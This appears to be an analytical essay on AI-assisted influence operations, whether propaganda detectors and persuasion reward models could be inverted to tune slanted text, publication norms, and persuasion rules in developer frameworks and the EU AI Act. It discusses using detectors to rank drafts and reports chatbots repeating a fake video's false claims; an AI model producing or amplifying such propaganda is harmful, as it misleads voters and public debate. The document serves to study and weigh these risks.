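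Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, give the best public view of an operation that collects data to improve its messages. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the documents suggest the company uses generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A podcast by Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes what the documents call a "Smart Propaganda System", which collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas that are hard to shut down. According to The Diplomat's *For Beijing’s Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025), China-linked accounts increasingly use generative AI to create content and refine their operations.

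A company with profiles of its audience could use a program that ranks drafts, but it would want them ranked by how a particular group will react. GoLaxy's own data would be better for training such a program than news sentences labelled for bias. The descriptions above also concern capabilities, and a company selling propaganda services has reasons to make its system sound impressive.

Other evidence of testing is cruder. In June 2026, OpenAI described operators from China "testing narratives" against the construction of American data centres. This seems to mean trying out a theme to see whether it catches on, rather than comparing the wording of drafts. OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. The Russian operators behind Dark Clark reported results to their superiors, but they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused, so a generator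 tuned on such reports would be trained partly on false claims of success.

### Writing, distribution and credibility

DiResta argues that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign propaganda campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether those campaigns change public opinion. Much of the case for concern is about producing propaganda rather than influencing people with it. Axios quotes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, describing the new threat in terms of efficiency, speed and scale. DCWeekly's doubled output is also evidence about production.

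A rough calculation shows why the distinction matters for detectors. If $N$ people read a piece of propaganda and it moves their opinions by $e$ points on average, its total effect is

$$T = N \times e$$

Better wording raises $e$ and better distribution raises $N$. Doubling either one doubles the total, so the factor with more room to grow matters more. The scoring model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on real changes of opinion raised $e$ by roughly a third for the open-weight models. Differences in $N$ are far larger. When OpenAI revisited a campaign it calls Stop News, the main X account had 172 followers, and none of its top posts had more than four retweets. If only one in a thousand followers of the largest outlet in the Bogus Bylines case read an article, it would reach nearly 2,000 people, more than ten times the X account's following.

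Storm-1516 shows what good distribution can do. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interviewed Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, two Clemson researchers who had traced 11 of the operation's invented stories about luxury purchases by President Zelenskyy. The operation planted each story online and had influencers introduce it to communities inclined to believe it. Ordinary users then repeated it on their own. The researchers chose stories with a telltale word, such as "Cartier", that almost nobody had used about Zelenskyy before, and counted how many posts about him contained it. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on X.

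That figure probably overstates the operation's usual success, because the 11 stories were well documented and failed stories are less likely to be. A count of keywords also includes posts that mock or debunk the story. Linvill argues that the operators want to change what people talk about more than what they believe, partly because politicians may take the conversation as a sign of public opinion. If he is right, $e$ is the wrong quantity to maximise, and a tool for making text more persuasive would improve something the operators care little about.

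The campaigns differ greatly in how their material travelled and how far it got:

| Campaign | Main route to an audience | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Stop News | Its own accounts, some with an AI newsreader | About 255,000 YouTube views across 50 videos, but no sign of wider sharing |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Batches of social media comments | Little attention |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | About a dozen existing outlets | Nearly 100 articles |
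| Dark Clark, Peru | Schools, then news reports | A public response from a European politician |
| Storm-1516, Zelenskyy stories | Influencers on X | About 8% of posts about him in the following week |

The three campaigns at the bottom all relied on audiences that someone else had built. OpenAI similarly concluded from its own investigation that attempts to place stories in established media appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. Persuasion experiments can't measure this difference in reach because the researchers show the message to every participant.

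Influence operations that borrow an audience usually borrow credibility too, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. One Russian campaign comes close to testing credibility alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank with copied academic papers and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that it listed real experts who had never agreed to take part. The institute still attracted only a small audience. Looking credible apparently doesn't attract readers unless someone who already has an audience shares the material.

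Chatbots may become another way for influence operations to make their claims look impartial. In October 2026 a Russia-linked fake video accused a US Senate candidate in Texas of misconduct, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. A user who gets the accusation from one of these tools gets it from a source that seems to have no stake in it, and doesn't see the original wording.

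Writing quality still matters where a text has to get past an editor. Linvill told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranian operators, because it gave them language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks they would have found this much harder a few years earlier. So better writing can raise $N$, and distribution can't be the only constraint. But the writing helped because it was fluent, natural English, which an ordinary language model can produce. A bias score would not have measured that fluency, and a text that scored high for bias might well have put an editor off.

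A low bias score could be more useful to such an operation, because it might identify the drafts that editors are least likely to reject as propaganda. But the operators got nearly 100 articles published with ChatGPT's ordinary editing. A detector could have added to that total only the articles that editors rejected for sounding too slanted, and no public count of those exists.

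## Withholding generators and regulating manipulative text

Researchers who worry about inversion often publish their detector and promise to withhold any model that writes propaganda. The promise protects people only if such a model exists and a propagandist can't easily replace it. NewsLens, *Faking Fake News* and *When Agents Persuade* differ greatly in what they published. AI companies and the European Union have rules on manipulative text, but they wrote them with much larger systems in mind.

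### What the researchers held back

Bose published everything he had for NewsLens, including the code, a notebook for running it on free hardware and the prompts for all five agents. He says he does not release "fine-tuned propaganda-generation models", but NewsLens involved no fine-tuning, so there was no such model to release.

Bose's other, more relevant warning is that someone could amplify a model's biases by rewriting the prompts that give the agents their political personas. He recommends openness about prompts and human oversight where the stakes are high. These measures wouldn't restrain a propagandist, though they would help an honest newsroom.

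Huang and McKeown withheld their generator but released the code for their detectors and the articles the generator had written. They feared the generator could be used to write fake news for political gain, false medical and financial advice, and fabricated evidence in legal cases. But their paper explains how the generator works, and they built it from a public language model and public data, so a competent researcher could make another.

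Withholding the generator made some work harder for other researchers. Huang and McKeown enlarged their collection of generated articles without having people check the additions, and a detector trained on the larger collections kept improving until they were about five times the original size. Anyone who has only the 2,256 released articles would need a new generator to get that gain, and so would anyone working in a language other than English. The paper lists producing harder training data for detectors as an appropriate use of the generator, but other researchers can't use it for that without rebuilding it.

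The released articles are of little use to a propagandist because they retell old news. One published example alters a report from Libya dated April 2011. The dataset also marks the false passages, which could help researchers build detectors that show readers what is wrong with an article.

Jose and colleagues printed their prompts in an appendix so that others could repeat the study, but they share their paired training articles only on request. The prompts are probably more useful to a beginner than the articles, and they make it easy to recreate much of the data. Access on request is also a weak barrier. Gupta and colleagues got their bias detector by asking a news site for it for research, but someone with worse motives could have claimed the same purpose.

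For ethical reasons, Jose and colleagues did not build agents that plan and publish propaganda on their own. This is more reliable than withholding a finished system, because nobody can leak or steal one that was never built, but it doesn't stop other people from building their own.

### GPT-2 and Grover

The debate about withholding text generators goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to publish its largest version. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse and spam. It published the smallest version at once and the rest in stages, as it recounts in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

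Zellers and colleagues argued for releasing Grover, their news-writing model, but they initially gave the largest version only to researchers who applied for it.

| 2019 | Release |
|---|---|
| February | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters |
| May | GPT-2 with 355 million parameters; Zellers and colleagues announce Grover |
| August | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters; outsiders publish a copy of the largest version |
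| September | Largest Grover, with 1.5 billion parameters, becomes public |
| November | Largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters |

Brown University researchers Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen made the August copy. They write in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that they adapted Grover's published code and used about $50,000 of cloud computing. The publication of Grover's code had therefore made it easier to rebuild the model OpenAI was withholding. By the time OpenAI finished its staged release, anyone could download two models of the same size.

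When OpenAI released the last version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also cited a survey by partners at Cornell University, in which people gave text from the largest model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. The next largest model scored 6.72, so the final release made little difference to how believable the output was.

These results don't show whether the delay prevented any harm. Misuse of a text generator is hard to see from outside, and there is no comparison case in which OpenAI released GPT-2 all at once. The delay did give OpenAI and its partners nine months to study detection and misuse before the largest model was released. A similar delay would achieve much less for a propaganda generator in 2026, because people can already download general models that write propaganda on request.

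### What each kind of release could add

Developers can publish some parts of a detection project and withhold others, and the risks differ considerably from part to part. The table compares six things a team might release. Its last column assumes someone who can download and run an open-weight model.

| Release | What it could add for a propagandist | What defenders lose without it | How easy it is to rebuild |
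|---|---|---|---|
| Technique list | Very little, since models already use the techniques | A common standard for labelling and comparing detectors | Already public in many versions |
| Labelled data | Material for fine-tuning, mainly in languages that models write badly | The means to train and check detectors | Rough copies are easy; expert labels are expensive |
| Detector | A way to check drafts against a platform that uses the same detector | Independent tests of its errors and political lean | Easy with a prompt or public data |
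| Paired examples | Training data that works in either direction | A way to train models out of writing propaganda | Easy, because a model can write the missing half |
| Persuasion reward model | A score that follows changes in opinion | A way to study which messages persuade | Hard, because it needs experiments on many people |
| Generator | A hidden lean or fewer refusals, but little extra skill | Fresh examples for training detectors | Usually easy for articles |

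The persuasion reward model is the best candidate for withholding. It is hard to rebuild, and the one Hackenburg and colleagues trained made open-weight models more persuasive.

Technique lists can be more detailed than the table suggests. Phan and colleagues list 38 techniques and note which side benefits if a writer uses each one unevenly. For example, omitting the background to an event favours whatever interpretation that background would have undermined. A propagandist could read this as advice, though fairly obvious advice. Phan and colleagues also published the prompts for their scoring models.

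Their project shows how defenders can use such a release. Their retrained model scored 98% on another group's public test of even-handedness, up from 82% before retraining and higher than any leading model they tested. They want AI companies to make the list and the training method a standard part of testing and fine-tuning, which would hardly be possible if both were secret.

Someone could reverse the method, but simpler ways to make a model partisan already exist. Phan and colleagues cite earlier work by David Rozado, who found that light fine-tuning could move a model to any position on the political spectrum. Withholding the 38 techniques would not have prevented such fine-tuning.

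### Arguments about publication

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe offer a way to weigh these risks in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They ask whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers more than defenders. For attackers, it matters whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can put it to use. A simple formula captures most of this side of the argument:

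$$\text{added harm} \approx (1-c) \times a \times u$$

Here $c$ is the share of propagandists who would have the released item or an equivalent anyway, $a$ is the share of the others who can use it, and $u$ is the uplift they get from it. The harm is small if $1-c$, $a$ or $u$ is close to zero, because the three are multiplied. For a technique list, $c$ is close to 1. For a bias detector, $u$ may be close to zero, because nobody has shown that a high score makes an article more persuasive. For a persuasion reward model, $c$ is low and $u$ is probably above zero, so it deserves more caution.

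Shevlane and Dafoe also consider defence, asking whether anyone has the resources to look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. They warn AI researchers against uncritically copying the habits of computer security, where experts often publish weaknesses so that companies will fix them. Publishing a new way of manipulating readers could help attackers for years, because nobody can fix people's susceptibility to misleading articles the way a company fixes software, by sending an update to millions of machines. This is a reason for caution with persuasion research, but much less so with detectors, because they are meant as a defence.

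One argument for withholding Huang and McKeown's generator is that few people need it, and those who do can ask for it or build one. Another is that withholding it slows down people who can download a program but can't train a model. The second argument was reasonable when their paper was first posted in early 2022, because ChatGPT didn't exist yet and few free models followed written instructions well. Someone without technical skills can now get a slanted article from a free chatbot, so withholding a generator no longer slows them down much.

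Withholding may also establish a norm of considering misuse before publication, and a field with that habit will be better prepared when someone builds a more dangerous tool. In *Thorny Roses* (2023), Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology and found that most were concerned about misuse of their research but did little about it. They define dual use as the malicious reuse of research developed without harmful intent, and they propose a checklist for authors to complete when submitting a paper. One item is whether anyone could use the work to manipulate people deliberately, for instance by spreading disinformation.

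A bias detector's developer would probably have to answer yes to the checklist question, but so would the developer of a translation program or a spelling corrector, because the question covers whether misuse is possible and not whether the work makes it easier. Bose's warning has the same weakness. If such statements become routine, readers will find it harder to notice the ones that matter. The checklist would be more useful if developers were asked what their work lets people do that a general language model doesn't.

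The main argument against secrecy is that it prevents outsiders from checking the research. Bose published the prompts for NewsLens and the score of every article. Without the prompts, readers could not see that its worked examples resemble one of the test articles, and without the scores they could not find the errors in his averages. A detector that wrongly flags one party's language could do harm if a platform relied on it, and independent researchers need access to find such faults. A company might also cite the danger of misuse when its real aim is to avoid scrutiny or competition.

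Olejnik thinks policy relies too much on making models safe. He argues that blanket bans on general-purpose tools are unlikely to work once a model's weights are public. He would put more effort into transparency, auditing, intelligence gathering and disrupting the systems that coordinate a campaign's accounts.

Olejnik's reason is that an operator can replace a language model in an afternoon, but servers and posting software are harder to change. Investigators can look for accounts that reply at nearly the same moment, post on a suspiciously regular schedule or reuse slightly altered phrases. These signs don't depend on how biased the text is, so they would remain even if a propagandist used a detector to make every post sound neutral. Olejnik wants platforms to keep records of whole conversations, within the limits of privacy law, so that independent researchers can study how accounts behave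 over time.

Olejnik may underrate model safety measures, since refusals and account bans cause at least some trouble for operators who still use commercial chatbots. But his argument applies strongly to detectors. If restricting the generator does little once capable models are public, restricting a classifier that helps choose among the generator's drafts will do even less.

### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

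Large AI developers publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's framework covered persuasion at first. In the 2023 beta version, OpenAI tracked four risks, each rated from low to critical: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), text written by the model was no more persuasive than human writing overall but was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. That put GPT-4o just inside the medium risk level for persuasion.

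In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The new version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It also lists possible dangers that OpenAI is still researching, and persuasion isn't among them. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

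OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion is measurable, as the experiments on opinion change show. It probably failed the last two criteria, because propaganda is much older than AI and usually works slowly enough for other people to respond.

A system that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. This requirement no longer applies to persuasion, however good a model becomes at changing people's minds.

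In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe said OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company's new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is one way to give a model a hidden political lean, though Adler wasn't talking about propaganda.

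In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's framework the big change he is "definitely not okay with". He had considered its inclusion one of the best parts of the first version because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it.

Persuasion doesn't seem to have returned to OpenAI's list of tracked categories. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical cybersecurity threshold. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still listed the same three categories as in 2025.

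Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold above which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The level remains in version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published that April.

To reach the threshold, a model must be able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations over the course of people's interactions with it, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. Google DeepMind (2026) connects the threshold with the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

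The wording fits a chatbot much better than an article generator, because someone who reads a propaganda article on a website never interacts with the model that wrote it. A generator could fill hundreds of sites with slanted news without meeting the threshold as literally worded.

The framework also measures added harm against a world without generative AI, but the relevant baseline for a detector is a language model answering a plain request. Under Google's definition, a general model could count as dangerous because it helps propagandists a great deal, and a detector that improves the model's articles slightly, or not at all, would not change that assessment.

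When a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind must develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body must then approve the model before the company releases it externally. Google DeepMind also recommends security measures to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups from stealing the model. It doesn't recommend stronger protection, because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself against it. This leaves a gap, since states run many influence operations and some states are capable of stealing a model.

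OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to agree that persuasion causes harm slowly. OpenAI tracks a risk only if its harm would be fast or irreversible, while Google DeepMind cited the slowness as a reason for weaker security but kept the threshold. Google DeepMind's approach seems better suited to a capability that is still improving, because the company at least continues to check how persuasive its models are.

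OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind may accept more risk if equally capable public models have weaker protections. The same reasoning makes withholding a detector seem pointless. When several companies reason this way, each can justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the others, and the standard falls even though no single release adds much risk.

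Both frameworks are companies' rules for their own models, so they don't apply to a university team that fine-tunes a small classifier as a detector.

### Usage policies and licences

Usage policies limit what customers may do with a company's models. OpenAI's restrictions on campaigning and lobbying can affect even honest political work. Anthropic and Google also forbid deceptive political uses of their models. These policies apply to a detector built on a commercial model, but analysing propaganda doesn't break them. Using the detector's output to write covert propaganda with the same service would break them, just as writing it without the detector would.

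The rules are weaker for models that people run themselves. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 forbids using the model to create or promote disinformation, but Meta can't see what people do with it on their own computers. Mistral 7B, the second model that Bose used, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use the model for.

Detector developers could attach similar conditions to their own work. A licence that prohibits propaganda would give them grounds to object if a company openly misused the tool, but it would be of little use against an anonymous operator. It might also deter journalists who are unsure whether quoting or recreating slanted text violates it.

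### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans certain kinds of manipulation. Article 5 prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
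- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Slanted articles would often fall outside this ban. A piece full of loaded language may shift readers' opinions by a few points without leading anyone to a harmful decision, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it had. An AI system that deceived people into refusing urgent medical treatment would be a much clearer violation. The ban depends on a system's effects on people, so a bias detector's score could neither prove nor rule out a violation.

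A detector used as intended doesn't manipulate anyone, so Article 5 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply to it. The Act also exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Free and open-source systems have a separate exemption, but it doesn't cover banned practices or the Act's transparency duties. Someone who built a detector into a manipulative system could be liable for that system, but Article 5 doesn't make the detector's developer responsible for every later use.

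The transparency duties in Article 50 are more relevant to ordinary propaganda. The provider of a system that generates text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, with exceptions such as routine editing help. Since August 2026, anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

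These disclosure duties apply regardless of slant. A neutral weather warning may need a disclosure if a model wrote it, while a vicious article by a human columnist doesn't. The exception for edited text is sensible for newspapers, but the owner of a fake news site could claim that an editor had read everything. People running a covert campaign would probably ignore the duty anyway, because admitting that a machine wrote the articles would expose the deception.

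Article 50 is nevertheless the rule most likely to affect a detector. A classifier that returns only a label and a number generates no text for readers, but NewsLens writes explanations and a summary of each article. A company that offered it to readers in the EU might have to mark that text as artificial, and a website that published the summaries without human review might have to disclose their origin. Bose's code on its own, published for research, probably doesn't trigger either duty. Where the duties do apply, they require telling readers that a machine wrote the analysis, which wouldn't make inversion any harder.

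The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models that such systems are built on. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how developers can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers who don't sign still have the same legal duties.

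The code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in these models, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines the risk as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or people who make important decisions. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, which commits it to assessing this risk even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

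A small detector is nowhere near the threshold. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of words or word fragments the model processes. Jose and colleagues had 844 articles for their article detector and trained it for at most ten passes. RoBERTa-large has about 355 million parameters and reads up to 512 fragments at a time. If the detector read that much of every article, the total comes to about $9 \times 10^{15}$ operations, roughly a billion times below the threshold. RoBERTa's original training took far more computing, but it was still more than a thousand times below.

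Many useful generators are below the threshold too. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which investigators suspect CopyCop's operators used, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. This implies about $7 \times 10^{23}$ training operations, a fourteenth of the threshold. The European Commission can designate smaller models as having systemic risk, but it would have little reason to choose an old and fairly weak one.

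Fine-tuning such a model on propaganda wouldn't normally change its status. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Training on a few thousand articles takes a tiny fraction of that. The code is therefore aimed at the most capable models, although the best-documented propaganda sites seem to have used much smaller ones.

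The EU law closest to Olejnik's advice is the Digital Services Act. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, including those from coordinated fake accounts. A platform that used a bias detector for this would have a good reason not to let outsiders test unlimited drafts against the exact version it runs. This restriction would be narrower than keeping detectors secret in general, and researchers could still get access to look for errors.
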